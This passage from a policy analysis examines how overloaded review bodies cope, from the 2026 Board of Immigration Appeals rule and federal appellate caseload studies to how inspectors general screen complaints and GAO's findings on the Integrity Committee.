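The department issued the rule without first asking for public comment. In March, a day before it was due to take effect, Judge Randolph Moss of the federal trial court in Washington struck down the default dismissals, the 10-day deadline and the waiver of unlisted arguments. He held that changes this significant needed public notice and comment, but did not find the restrictions themselves unlawful. Other parts of the rule stayed in force (Sury 2026, *New BIA Procedural Rules*). Both sides now file their briefs at the same time, and the Board must decide a case within 90 days of completing the record, or 180 days if three members hear it.

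The department then collected 1,615 comments and, on November 17, 2026, published a final rule that takes effect on December 17. The official abstract, reproduced in NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), describes the changes in the final rule as "minor". The rule restores the provisions that Moss struck down. Valdez (2026), in *United States to Reinstate Immigration Appeal Restrictions on December 17*, reports that it keeps the interim version's 10-day vote and 15-day dismissal order.

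### The government's reasons and the objections

The department's main argument is that the Board almost always agrees with the judge below. Between October 2023 and mid-September 2025, it sustained 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits, or about 0.2%. The department reasons that because nearly everyone loses, quick dismissals would let people reach a federal court in weeks instead of years. They would also discourage people from filing hopeless appeals to postpone deportation. The members could then work through the 200,000 pending cases and, after that, concentrate on new legal questions. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours stricter immigration enforcement, supports the change on much the same grounds in *CIS Comments on the Immigration Courts’ Appellate Efficiency Rule*.

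The 0.2% figure may understate how often immigration judges make mistakes, because it leaves out cases that the Board sent back to them, a common way for appeal bodies to deal with a mistake. The department notes that such orders can have other causes, such as an out-of-date background check, but it does not say how many followed from an error. The success rate could also be low because the Board misses errors. The Board's agreement with immigration judges can't rule this out, since critics also dispute the Board's accuracy.

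They also doubt that members will really look at each case. The department promised in the interim rule that the Board would consider the entire record before deciding whether to dismiss. At the fiscal 2025 rate, about 400 appeals would arrive each working day, or 27 for each of 15 members, although some would be bond appeals and other exempt cases. Under the older regulations, which remain in force until December 17, the Board can summarily dismiss an appeal only once the record is complete. A 10-day limit leaves little time to prepare a transcript and read it.

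Alan Viard, an economist at the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, makes a different objection. His *Trump Administration Renews Effort to Impede Fair Consideration of Deportation Cases* (2026) treats the November rule as a revival of the one that Moss blocked. According to a summary in EconoTimes' *US Cuts Deportation Appeal Deadline to 10 Days, Raising Fairness Concerns* (2026), Viard accepts that the department has fixed the procedural fault but thinks the result is just as unfair. Someone who misses the 10-day deadline will probably also lose the chance to go to court. If they meet it with a hurried notice, the court may refuse to consider whatever the notice left out.

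The department had cited as a safeguard the Board's ability to excuse late appeals in exceptional circumstances. *U.S. Revokes Key Protection for Immigration Appeals, Shortens Deadline to 10 Days* (Navarro, 2026) reports that six days later, on November 23, the Board ruled that it could not excuse them. An immigrant in detention without a lawyer now has 10 days to find one, raise a $1,030 filing fee or ask for a waiver, and identify every legal error in the decision. The department points out that people can look for a lawyer before the judge rules, and that someone whose appeal the Board dismisses has up to 55 days in total to find one before the deadline for going to court, but only people who file the first notice on time get those 55 days.

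Fourteen former members of the Board opposed the interim rule in a *Comment from Former Appellate Immigration Judges* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, warns that the change would overwhelm the federal courts. The department expects no significant increase in the share of immigrants who go to court, though it concedes that faster dismissals could mean more petitions each year. The experience after 2002 favours the critics. Immigrants went to court in far greater numbers then, even though at least one Board member had considered the merits of their appeals.

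The Brennan Center also counted 87 precedent-setting Board decisions since President Trump returned to office, and found that all but one narrowed immigrants' rights. The count comes from an opponent of the administration's policy and can't show whether the Board read the law correctly. It is relevant to the plan to reserve the Board's attention for novel questions, because a reviewer that mostly sets rules has more influence than one that mostly corrects errors. The Attorney General, who also oversees immigration judges, picks the people who choose the cases.

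### Paying for more decisions

When appeals outran capacity in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, reviewers still had to answer them and were given the resources to do so. Hospitals and other providers who lose a payment dispute at the first two levels can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who by statute should rule within 90 days. The Government Accountability Office found that appeals at this level rose from 41,733 in fiscal 2010 to 432,534 in fiscal 2014, largely because contractors had begun auditing old hospital claims. By late 2015, more than 800,000 appeals were waiting.

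At first, the government reduced the backlog partly by settling. In 2014 it offered hospitals 68% of the disputed amount on certain short inpatient stays if they dropped their appeals. The American Hospital Association had meanwhile sued over the missed deadlines, and in November 2018 a federal judge set a timetable for cutting the remaining 426,594 appeals by 19% by the end of fiscal 2019, 49% by the end of 2020, 75% by the end of 2021 and 100% by the end of 2022. Congress had already raised the hearing office's budget to $182.3 million for fiscal 2018, which paid for many more judges and staff. By the spring of 2022 the backlog had fallen by almost 90%.

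The court order worked once there was money to carry it out, but it would probably have failed alone. The health department had argued for years that it could not lawfully clear the cases with the judges it had, and the court's earlier timetable was overturned on appeal for that reason.

More than 1.1 million people were waiting for a Social Security disability hearing at the end of fiscal 2016, and the average wait reached 605 days in fiscal 2017. The agency hired judges and support staff, and by the end of fiscal 2019 the number waiting had fallen to about 575,000. Fewer people were also requesting hearings by then, so hiring explains only part of the drop. There were still long delays at an earlier stage, where more than a million people were waiting for a first decision on their claims by 2023, before that backlog also fell.

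The agency's Appeals Council, one level above the hearing judges, can already decline to review a case, but in fiscal 2015 it took more than a year per case on average. Being able to decline cases saves time only if staff can do it quickly, and they have to read the medical file before they can tell whether the decision has a flaw.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal and discipline, lost its capacity for a different reason, a shortage of members. Its administrative judges decide cases first, and three presidential appointees review those decisions. Review requires a quorum of two, which the board lacked from January 2017 to March 2022. The administrative judges kept working, but 3,793 cases built up awaiting review. Employees could avoid the wait by going straight to a federal appeals court. New members decided nearly all of the inherited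 cases within about three years of arriving.

By late May 2025, amid the Trump administration's mass firings, employees had filed more than 11,000 appeals since the previous October, about twice as many as in a normal full year. The president had also removed a board member, and the board again had no quorum from April to October 2025. In the earlier formula, V had doubled while C at the top level was zero. The administration controlled both, since it dismissed the employees who were appealing and decided whether to fill the empty seats.

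### One judge in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals against 46 states. It has to answer every application, and by September 2011 about 160,000 were pending. Most had no chance of succeeding, often because the applicant had not tried the national courts first or had missed the deadline.

Protocol 14, a treaty amendment that took effect in June 2010, let a single judge of the European Court of Human Rights reject a plainly inadmissible application, which had previously required three judges. The judge cannot be from the country the complaint is about and works from a summary prepared by the Court's lawyers. The applicant cannot appeal the decision. In 2013 single judges disposed of about 80,000 applications, while the Court delivered judgments covering fewer than 4,000. The backlog had fallen below 65,000 by the end of 2015.

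The European Court of Human Rights' single-judge procedure looks much like the American Board's streamlining of 1999 and 2002. It drew a similar complaint, because for years the Court told rejected applicants only that they had failed to meet the admissibility conditions, without saying which one. The Court began giving brief individual reasons in 2017. The single judge can reject only clearly inadmissible applications and must pass on the rest, whereas under the Board's 2026 rule a strong appeal can fail because it raises no novel question or attracts too few votes.

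### What courts can do with a small share

The federal courts sit above all the American boards and see even fewer cases. By Gelbach and Marcus's figures, about 3% of Social Security disability decisions reach court. They do not think courts can justify their work in this area by correcting errors one at a time, and argue instead for "problem-oriented oversight". A judge who reads many files from one agency can recognise a recurring fault, such as a stock paragraph that hearing judges paste into decisions in place of reasons. The court can then criticise the practice until the agency changes it.

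How much a court can learn about an agency's mistakes depends more on the number of cases it sees than on the share. Suppose a fault affects one decision in ten. A court that reads five randomly chosen files has a 59% chance of seeing no example (0.9⁵). If it reads 100, it can expect about ten examples, whether the files came from a thousand decisions or a million. Real appeals aren't a random sample, and a court never sees mistakes that no one appeals. But courts that review 3% of an agency's work can still see enough cases to learn a good deal about it.

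In immigration, pressure from the courts worked, at least in part. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Chicago, flooded with cases from the streamlined Board, wrote that immigration adjudication had fallen below minimum standards of legal justice. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales ordered a review in January 2006, and that summer he announced reforms that included enlarging the Board to 15 members. The department was free to do less. The improvement did not last, as the later backlogs show.

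Problem-oriented oversight also depends on a board explaining its decisions, because a court can then see recurring errors in the board's reasoning. A default dismissal contains no reasoning, so the court has only the immigration judge's decision and whatever arguments the immigrant managed to list in 10 days.

### Deciding cases and deciding less

| Reviewer and period | Change in backlog | Main cause |
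|---|---|---|
| Medicare hearings, 2018–2022 | 426,594, cut by almost nine-tenths | More judges deciding cases |
| Social Security hearings, 2016–2019 | 1.1 million to about 575,000 | More decisions and fewer requests |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2022–2025 | 3,793 to nearly none | New members deciding cases |
| Board of Immigration Appeals, 2002–2006 | 57,949 to about 28,000 | One member in place of three, often without reasons |
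| Strasbourg court, 2011–2015 | About 160,000 to under 65,000 | One judge rejecting inadmissible cases |

The first three reviewers mostly cleared their backlogs by deciding cases to the usual standard, which took money, appointments and several years. Medicare's earlier settlements were an exception because they ended disputes without anyone ruling on them. The immigration board of 2002 and the Strasbourg court still decided every case, but gave each one less review. Whether that was a loss depends on how many cases needed fuller review. The loss was probably small in Strasbourg, where most applications failed on simple grounds, and larger in deportation cases, which often depend on whether a judge believed a witness.

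The 2026 immigration rule is the only one of these responses that lets a reviewer end an ordinary appeal without deciding whether the decision below was right. It does not directly affect the existing backlog. If the Board's members still complete about 45,000 cases a year and work only on old appeals, they will need about five years to clear the 219,945 that were pending at the end of 2025. The published figures may improve much sooner. Each default dismissal is a final decision of the Board, so if the office counts it as a completed appeal, completions could double or triple in a year even if the members examine no more cases than before.

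## Does an overloaded reviewer check less carefully?

A review rate measures how many decisions a reviewer examined, not how closely, so a court can decide every case it receives and still check less carefully than it used to. The US federal courts of appeals, for example, have to act on every appeal. According to U.S. Courts (2025), the twelve regional courts received 41,824 appeals in the year to September 2025 and closed 40,411, so they nearly kept up, but the appeals they closed got very different amounts of attention.

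| How the appeal ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff closed it on procedural grounds | 11,082 | 27.4% |
| A judge closed it on procedural grounds | 3,293 | 8.1% |
| The court joined it to another appeal | 1,718 | 4.3% |
| Judges decided it from the written briefs | 18,520 | 45.8% |
| Judges decided it after oral argument | 5,798 | 14.3% |

Procedural endings include late filings and settled cases. The last two rows are decisions "on the merits", meaning judges ruled on whether the decision below should stand. These courts reviewed nearly every appeal if closing one counts as review, and about one in seven if review means that judges heard argument.

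### How appeals courts divide their attention

In 1950, judges had time to hear argument and publish a full opinion in every case. Levy cites several estimates of how many cases an appellate judge could properly handle in a year, ranging from 60 to 100. Filings have fallen by about a quarter since 2011, but they still come to about 250 for each of the 167 judgeships that existed then.

The courts cope by sorting appeals into tracks. Cases that seem important or difficult go to oral argument. In the rest, staff attorneys, who work for the whole court rather than one judge, usually read the briefs and draft a decision for the judges to approve. McAlister quotes one judge who called the urge to rubber-stamp these drafts "great". The official tables don't record who drafted a decision, so they can't be used to count the rulings staff wrote, but most of those rulings were probably among the 18,520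 decided without argument.

Most decisions are also "unpublished", which means later courts may consider them but don't have to follow them. According to U.S. Courts, 85.9% of merits decisions are unpublished, ranging from 61.9% in the First Circuit to 92.2% in the Ninth. Most unpublished decisions give at least some reasons, but the Eighth Circuit issued 995 of its 1,885 merits decisions without comment.

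Oral argument varies even more. U.S. Courts reports that oral argument preceded 9.7% of merits decisions in the Third Circuit and 50.8% in the Second Circuit, which is based in New York. The Second Circuit's figure is unusually high because it includes 411 bankruptcy appeals, apparently a large batch of related cases. Without bankruptcy cases, the share is about 41%.

Judges seem to have kept these habits after the pressure eased. The unpublished share was 87.8% between 2015 and 2020, barely changed even though filings had declined. The mix of cases may be different now, but judges show little sign of using the extra time to publish more.

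### A natural experiment

Spending less time on a case doesn't necessarily change who wins it. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) starts from the suspicion of two federal appeals judges, John Gibbons and Richard Posner, that heavy caseloads had made their courts more willing to uphold trial judges' rulings. Posner later seemed less worried, writing in 2006 that he had "no impression that quality has fallen". Reversal rates had dropped over the decades as caseloads grew, but this may have been only because weak appeals, including many from prisoners, were growing fastest.

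Huang studied a jump in workload whose cause was unrelated to the appeals under study. Immigration cases surged after the Board of Immigration Appeals' streamlining in 2002, and about three-quarters of them had begun in areas covered by the Second and Ninth Circuits. Total caseloads in those two courts rose by more than 40%, while caseloads in the other circuits changed little.

Huang then looked at civil appeals instead of the immigration cases, on subjects from contracts and copyright to job discrimination. Immigration appeals skip the federal trial courts, so the surge could not have changed how trial judges handled civil cases. The most likely connection between the two kinds of case was that they competed for the same appeals court's time.

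The sample covered civil appeals closed between October 1997 and September 2005. Huang excluded asbestos cases, and also excluded prisoners' suits because Congress had recently changed the law on them. A case counted as a reversal if the appeals court undid any part of the trial court's ruling or sent the case back. Huang measured how much the reversal rate changed in each flooded court and subtracted the change in the nine other numbered circuits, a method called difference-in-differences.

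Before the surge, from 1999 to 2001, the Second Circuit reversed in about 10% of civil appeals and the Ninth in about 13%. The table gives the estimated effect of the surge after three years, in percentage points. The ranges come from two assumptions about how long the extra cases took to affect the courts' work.

| Civil appeals included | Second Circuit | Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| All | −3.8 | −3.9 to −4.2 |
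| Only those where every party had a lawyer | −4.8 to −5.1 | −4.5 to −4.7 |
| Only those with lawyers and no federal government party | −6.0 to −6.7 | −3.6 to −4.0 |

A fall of about four percentage points is large when the starting rate is so low. The Second Circuit issued about 62 reversals for every 100 it would have issued at the old rate, and the Ninth issued about 70.

The narrower samples test two other possible explanations for the fall. Special staff handle appeals from people without lawyers, so a disturbance in that part of the court might have caused it. The government had also moved some of its lawyers to immigration cases, which could have affected how well it argued its civil appeals. The fall persisted without either group of appeals, and also when Huang accounted for the share of judges appointed by Republican presidents.

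An earlier crisis in the Second Circuit provided a second test. Between 1996 and 1998, vacancies grew until five of the court's 13 seats were empty, and the Senate then suddenly filled four of them. Reversals fell as the seats emptied and rebounded once the new judges arrived. Politics is unlikely to explain this, because the bench became more Democratic both when the judges left and when their replacements arrived. Reversals in the neighbouring Third Circuit stayed roughly level.

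The estimates rest on 352 quarterly observations from only 11 courts, two of which were flooded. Standard errors can be unreliable with so few courts, so the estimates are still less certain than they look, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

### Cases that never reached a panel

Part of the fall occurred before judges considered the merits. In *Measuring Judicial Discretion*, a preliminary draft of the study, Huang (2007) estimated that the surge raised the share of civil appeals that ended in dismissal by 6 to 7 percentage points and lowered the share that ended in reversal by 4 to 7 points. Reversals also fell among appeals decided on the merits, so dismissals can't account for the whole change.

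Extra dismissals might explain part of the drop in reversals. About half of all appeals ended in dismissal. If that share rose from 50% to 56.5%, merits decisions would fall by 13%. If the extra dismissed cases were as strong as the others, reversals would also fall by 13%, which is roughly a third to two-fifths of a four-point drop. If the courts mainly dismissed weak cases, the extra dismissals would explain less. Some of them may also have been settlements, which aren't a sign of careless review.

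### Worse decisions or different cases?

Lavie (2016), in *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure*, studied the same surge and reached a different conclusion about the Ninth Circuit. Lavie found that judges there dissented less often, while the Second Circuit reversed fewer cases and took longer to decide them. Lavie's explanation was that the Ninth Circuit had flexible procedures and could save time on them, whereas the Second Circuit still offered oral argument in most cases, so the pressure affected its decisions instead.

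Lavie estimated that the Second Circuit's reversal rate fell by 1.3 percentage points and treated this as a decline in quality. Jon Newman, a senior judge on that court and formerly its chief judge, objected strongly in *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation* (2017). Newman accepts the number but thinks a slight change in the mix of cases is the most likely cause. He adds that Lavie did not identify any decision that the court should have reversed but didn't, and that Lavie concedes in the original article that a changing docket might explain the fall.

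Newman also disputes that judges save time by upholding decisions, because a reversal may need to address only one winning argument, while an affirmance has to answer every major argument the appellant made. This is plausible for full opinions, and Newman cites several short reversals and long affirmances, but it applies less well to brief unpublished orders. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog is sceptical of both Huang and Lavie, but it reports that reversing takes longer than affirming in that circuit.

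The most useful part of Newman's reply is a hand count of the court's calendars. Filings in the Second Circuit rose by 66% between 2001 and 2005, but the number of cases that went before panels of judges rose by only 16%, from 1,325 in the term that began in August 2000 to 1,531 four years later. Most of the immigration cases were still waiting. Huang quotes a staff attorney who remembered narrow paths between mountains of briefs in the court's offices in September 2005. The count weakens the simplest version of Huang's explanation, that judges had far too many cases to read. The pressure may have fallen more on the staff who screened appeals and prepared them for the judges, which would fit the rise in dismissals.

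Newman was answering Lavie's estimate of 1.3 points, about a third of Huang's. A small change in the mix of cases could easily produce Lavie's estimate. To produce Huang's results, the mix would have had to worsen in both flooded courts at about the same time, but not in the comparison courts. It would also have had to worsen and then recover in the Second Circuit during the vacancy crisis. Huang also found that the number of civil appeals followed the same smooth path in the flooded courts as elsewhere. On balance, the evidence suggests that workload affected outcomes.

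Reversal rates can nonetheless move a lot for reasons unrelated to scrutiny. According to U.S. Courts, the D.C. Circuit's rate was 36.1% in the year to September 2025, because 153 of its 176 criminal appeals ended in reversal. Without criminal cases, the rate was about 12%. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog reports that the rate in the Second Circuit's civil cases jumped from under 3% to over 11% in 2005. Part of that jump could come from labelling, since courts use "reversed" and "remanded" inconsistently, which is why Huang combined the two.

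Even if the judges did look less closely, their decisions may not have got worse. Huang points out that an appeals court's main advantage over a trial judge is time to think. A court that loses some of that time may be right to overrule trial judges less often, because its reversals are more likely to be mistaken. People with good appeals would still lose more often, but the court would overturn fewer correct rulings by mistake.

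Anyone outside the court would have trouble noticing the change. The flooded courts could keep citing the same legal standards while applying them more leniently, and the Supreme Court mostly looks for conflicts that lower courts have stated explicitly. Huang calls these hidden differences "silent splits". Civil litigants didn't noticeably change how often they appealed, perhaps because they didn't know their chances had fallen.

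### What better evidence would look like

The most direct test would be to have experienced judges reread a random sample of civil appeals from before and during the surge, without knowing the dates or outcomes. If they would have reversed equally often in both periods, the cases were equally strong and the court had become less willing to reverse. If they would have reversed less often in the later period, the mix of cases had changed. Their rereading would also show whether the additional affirmances were mistakes, which can't be determined from reversal rates alone.

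An easier version would predict each appeal's chance of success from facts fixed before it reached the court, such as the subject and the type of ruling. If actual reversals fell but predicted ones did not, that would suggest lighter scrutiny. Researchers could also check whether the overloaded courts relied more on rules that let them avoid considering an argument, such as one a lawyer had failed to raise at trial.

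Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, reproduced Huang's pattern for the Second Circuit using the same administrative records. Reusing those records confirms the counts but can't rule out a change in the mix of cases. Howell then tried the CourtListener database, which holds nearly all published opinions but far fewer unpublished ones. The number of reversals stayed flat there, and Howell attributes this to the poor coverage. The missing reversals may instead have been mostly in unpublished decisions, which would mean the court kept up its scrutiny in prominent cases and relaxed it in routine ones.

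Howell's main study tested whether reversals rise when a legislature adds judges. It used more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts between 1970 and 2024. Each new judgeship was associated with a rise of about 0.5 percentage points in the reversal rate (the paper's results table shows 0.3), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 1.31. The interval includes zero, but its upper end would mean a rise of almost eight points for a court that gained six judges.

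The data were too weak for a firmer answer. Only four of the courts gained four or more judges at once, two in 1974 and two in 2021 and 2022. The share of published opinions in the database ranged from 33% in Virginia to 100% in several other states, and courts are more likely to publish when they reverse. Howell's software also recorded a different winner than a human reader did in roughly 14% of a test sample of 100 opinions. Howell could not identify which judges decided each case, so any effect might have come from the new judges' views rather than lighter workloads. Howell recommends looking only at judges who were on the court before it grew, and measuring whether their caseloads fell.

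### Is unequal attention defensible?

Levy assumes that Congress won't add many judges or take many cases away, and so asks how courts should use the judges they have. Levy treats judges' attention as an input that produces two outputs, correcting errors and developing the law. In this account, a court gets the most from its time by concentrating on cases where another hour is likely to change the result or clarify a rule. Levy concludes that courts broadly do this already while limiting inequality between cases, and suggests that staff attorneys specialise more and that courts get better at spotting which cases without oral argument need a judge's time. A reviewer of the article on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, calls the defence plausible but asks whether the two outputs can be separated, since a court that strains to correct one error may make bad law.

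McAlister objects that the system has a third, lower tier for people without lawyers, who bring nearly half of all appeals. The gap in decision length is widest between circuits. On average, a person without a lawyer in one circuit receives a decision less than a tenth as long as a similar person with a lawyer would receive in another.

McAlister argues that short decisions also slow the law's development in the areas where these people most often sue. Prisoners who claim that officials violated their rights often have to show that earlier cases had clearly established those rights, and a brief unpublished order does little to establish them. A court that treats such claims as routine therefore makes it harder for later claims to succeed. McAlister wants Congress to require a minimum explanation in every appeal that isn't frivolous, and to make the courts publish enough information for outsiders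 to see how they treat different groups.

Levy's defence depends on the courts knowing which cases need less attention. Reversal rates seem to support their choices, since the courts reversed in 4.7% of prisoners' appeals in cases without a federal government party, against 11.5% of other private civil appeals. But if Huang is right, reversal rates depend partly on how much attention cases get, so a low rate may partly result from thin review. A court could test this by sending a random sample of its nonargument cases to full argument and comparing the results with the decisions its staff had drafted.

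## How do inspectors general choose which complaints to investigate?

Inspectors general can leave most complaints uninvestigated, whereas appeals courts have to act on every appeal, however briefly. An inspector general works inside a government agency and leads the office that audits the agency's programmes and investigates misconduct by its employees, contractors and grant recipients. The Inspector General Act of 1978 created 12 of these posts, and the federal government now has 70, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Congress wanted to stop managers from controlling the audits and investigations of their own programmes.

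The Act lets inspectors general read agency records, subpoena documents and hire their own staff. The head of the agency can't block an investigation except in some national security cases. Inspectors general report to both the agency and Congress, normally every six months. If they find an especially serious problem, they can send a report to the agency head, who must pass it to Congress unaltered within seven days.

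However, inspectors general can only recommend changes. They can't reverse an agency's decision or order anyone else to reverse it, so they are weaker reviewers than courts. In fiscal 2016, for example, the Defense Department's inspector general recommended that the department find a way to list all the payments made by several of its programmes. DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) notes that the department still couldn't do this, and that it had failed for the 14th year in a row to produce reliable estimates of its improper payments. (OIG stands for "office of inspector general".)

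### From complaint to investigation

The Defense Department inspector general's hotline handles thousands of complaints a year, and the office has published many of its rules for sorting them. Suppose an Air Force sergeant complains that a supervisor steered a contract to a friend, then blocked the sergeant's promotion for objecting.

Hotline staff first check whether the complaint belongs with them. DoD OIG has listed contract fraud, conflicts of interest and reprisals against whistleblowers among the matters it takes, so this complaint qualifies. The office directs people with certain other problems to different offices. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, also advises that a local or command-level inspector general is usually faster.

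The staff then decide how urgent the complaint is. Hanscom Air Force Base's *IG hotline gives DoD employees options*, an older account, describes three levels of priority. Staff forwarded complaints about threats to life, health or safety the same day. They had three working days to forward complaints about reprisals or senior officials, and ten for everything else. The sergeant's complaint alleges a reprisal, so staff would have three working days to forward it.

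These deadlines cover only how quickly the hotline passes a complaint on. Federal News Network (2015) reported that a year earlier, a lower-priority tip could wait several months before the hotline passed it on, but that the office had since cleared the backlog.

More than half of complaints to the hotline do not become cases. According to Air Force Times' *Pentagon recovered millions from contractors using tip line, report shows* (2022), the hotline received over 8,000 allegations between October 2021 and March 2022 and opened 3,485 cases, which it sent to the responsible parts of the department. A newer fact sheet from DoW OIG, the same office under the department's new name, gives a similar proportion, with 9,609 cases from 22,341 contacts. Of the allegations in those cases, 7% were criminal, 31% concerned personal misconduct or ethics, and 22% concerned personnel matters. Someone has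 to deal with each complaint that becomes a case, but it may not require a full investigation.

The sergeant's reprisal claim would next get a preliminary inquiry. Federal law requires inspectors general to decide quickly whether a service member's reprisal complaint has enough evidence to justify an investigation. DoD OIG's *Complaint Intake*, a chapter of guidance, tells investigators to look for a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would support the allegation if nothing contradicted it. If nothing connects the blocked promotion to the sergeant's objection, the inspector general will probably close the complaint without a full investigation.

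The Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes the remaining steps in an appendix to *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026). Investigators and managers review the complaint, and the office's leaders decide what to do with it. They can investigate it themselves or hand it to another body, such as the Air Force's own inspector general, and check that body's work. If they can't finish within 180 days, they tell the whistleblower.

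The central office completes very few of these investigations itself. It completed 16 investigations into senior officials' misconduct, reprisals and related matters between April and September 2025, and 15 in the next six months, according to DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026). Those figures exclude criminal cases, which a separate branch investigates, and the work of the military services' own inspectors general.

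### What the ratios leave out

Between April and September 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general logged 9,286 allegations and opened 96 investigations, or about 1 for every 97 allegations, according to the office's *Semiannual Report to Congress*. The allegation count excludes about 6,251 calls, emails and other contacts that had nothing to do with the federal government. Including them would lower the ratio from 1.0% to 0.6%. In the following six months, the office logged 7,571 allegations, not counting about 4,523 other contacts, and opened 88 investigations.

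Other offices count complaints differently. GAO's own inspector general reports only the complaints it considers "substantive". It counted 58 between April and September 2025 and opened 13 investigations in that period. In the next six months, it counted 51 and opened nine. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services counts every contact with its hotline. It had 95,776 contacts between October 2025 and March 2026 and reviewed 40,815 of them for possible investigation, according to Becker's *Federal healthcare watchdog reports $5.6B in recoveries, savings*. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, reports that the office had 881 investigations in that period.

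| Office and period | What it counted | Investigations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice, April–September 2025 | 9,286 allegations | 96 opened | 1.0% |
| Justice, October 2025–March 2026 | 7,571 allegations | 88 opened | 1.2% |
| GAO, April–September 2025 | 58 substantive complaints | 13 opened | 22% |
| GAO, October 2025–March 2026 | 51 substantive complaints | 9 opened | 18% |
| Health and Human Services, October 2025–March 2026 | 95,776 hotline contacts | 881 conducted | 0.9% |

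GAO's inspector general leaves weak complaints out of its count, while the one at Health and Human Services (HHS) includes everyone who gets in touch. A 20-fold difference in investigation rates therefore doesn't mean that GAO's office is 20 times as diligent as the others. HHS's 881 investigations may also include some that began in earlier periods.

The Justice Department's inspector general received 968 complaints involving the FBI between April and September 2025. It opened nine investigations and referred 69 allegations to the FBI's Inspection Division, which handles misconduct internally. It treated most of the complaints as management issues and passed them to the FBI. The small number of investigations does not mean that the office neglected 99% of its complaints, because several people may report the same incident and many complaints are about matters that a manager should handle.

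Some investigations don't start with a complaint to the office. Seven of the Justice Department's investigators work part-time for a task force on pandemic loan fraud, which assigns them cases from across the government. A complaint can also be useful without leading to an investigation of anyone. In June 2024 someone complained about questions that the FBI had asked an employee who entered a restricted area near the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The inspector general reviewed how the FBI's Security Division prepared for such interviews and found poor training, supervision and legal advice. The FBI accepted all three resulting recommendations. That complaint may have done more good than many of the 96 investigations, but the ratio would count it as uninvestigated.

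A true neglect rate would be the share of complaints that deserved an investigation but didn't get one. If 150 of the 9,286 allegations deserved an investigation and the office investigated 90 of those, it neglected 40%. If 1,500 deserved one, it neglected 94%. The published ratio would be about 1% in both cases. Someone would have to reread a sample of the complaints the office didn't investigate to distinguish between the two cases.

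### What happens after a referral

Sending a complaint back to the agency saves the inspector general's time, and the agency's managers often know the people and rules involved. But those managers may have reasons to suppress it. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the head of an FBI field office had covered up a subordinate's alleged misconduct and reprimanded employees for reporting it. The alleged misconduct involved installing surveillance equipment on private property without consent or a court order. Although a single case can't establish how often this happens, it illustrates why an office that refers complaints needs to check how the agency handles them.

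The best recent evidence on whether offices make those checks is GAO's review of the Integrity Committee, which handles complaints against inspectors general and their senior staff. The committee is part of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, the coordinating body for inspectors general. The committee's six members, who include officials from the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics, all have full-time jobs elsewhere. The committee has no investigators of its own, so it pays other inspectors general to investigate.

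GAO found that the committee received 16,245 complaints between October 2020 and March 2025, which led to 460 cases (2.8%). The committee completed 15 investigation reports in the same period, about one for every 1,080 complaints. The caveats about the Justice Department's figures also apply here, since many complaints may have been about people outside the committee's authority.

One programme manager did the first sorting, an average of roughly 14 complaints every working day. The committee's rules required a lawyer to check each complaint that the manager judged frivolous. The chair dropped this check in January 2021 without recording the decision or changing the rules. The committee's lawyer told GAO that meeting agendas included some information about these complaints, so members could ask for more.

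GAO drew its random sample of 79 from the 460 cases that the committee had opened, so it did not measure how many complaints the manager wrongly rejected. If 1% of the other 15,785 complaints deserved an investigation, that would be about 158 investigations, more than ten times as many as the committee completed.

GAO estimated that the committee immediately acknowledged 97% of the people whose complaints became cases, and completed the paperwork for opening and reviewing cases 92% of the time. But only about 24% of cases met every deadline. In an estimated 49%, officials from the Justice Department or the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, took more than seven working days to decide whether the case should go to the committee. In 46%, members did not get a written legal analysis a week before their meeting, sometimes because the chair had allowed a spoken briefing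 instead.

GAO also examined five completed investigations, which took between 427 and 1,246 days. The law sets a target of 150 days. If an investigation runs over, the committee has to update Congress every 30 days, and it missed 10 of the 73 required updates.

The committee knew little about what the borrowed investigators were doing. They had agreed to report every month, but 37 of the 90 monthly updates were missing. The files contained no sign that the committee had checked the investigators' independence or reviewed their plans. Committee officials said they relied partly on peer review, in which one inspector general's office checks another's work. The investigating offices were supposed to tell the committee if a peer reviewer picked one of the committee's investigations, but it had never received such a notice.

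In four of the five investigations, the committee's final report differed from the investigators' conclusions, often without a clear explanation. In one, the investigators found that an official had not been candid with them. The committee disagreed because the events had happened four years before the investigation. The committee's conclusion may have been fairer, but the delay had made it hard to tell dishonesty from forgetting.

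GAO chose the five investigations to cover a variety of offices and outcomes, so its findings may not apply to the other ten. The findings also concern a committee that stayed responsible for each investigation and had a written agreement with the people conducting it. A hotline that only passes complaints to an agency may learn even less about what happens next.

The Council accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including restoring the lawyer's check and explaining disagreements with investigators. Its chair, Cheryl Mason, "concurred in principle" and attributed some of the problems to the reliance on other offices and the rotating membership, according to Government Executive's *Who watches the watchdogs?*. The committee's lawyer said the final reports were clear enough and told GAO that investigators would no longer say whether they thought an allegation was proved. Readers would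 then no longer see the disagreements, and would lose a useful check on the committee's judgement.

Some members of Congress want more drastic changes. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Mason in July about "significant failures" in the handling of complaints, and a House bill would abolish the Council. A coalition of transparency groups opposes the bill in CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026).

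### Small offices and large budgets

Inspectors general have small budgets compared with the spending they oversee. The Justice Department's office has almost 500 staff and received a direct appropriation of $139 million for fiscal 2025, while the department's drug-control work alone involved $10 billion that year. The State Department's office oversees more than $89 billion in programmes and operations, according to its *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026). The Integrity Committee has an annual budget of about $1.3 million, three full-time staff and a lawyer on loan.

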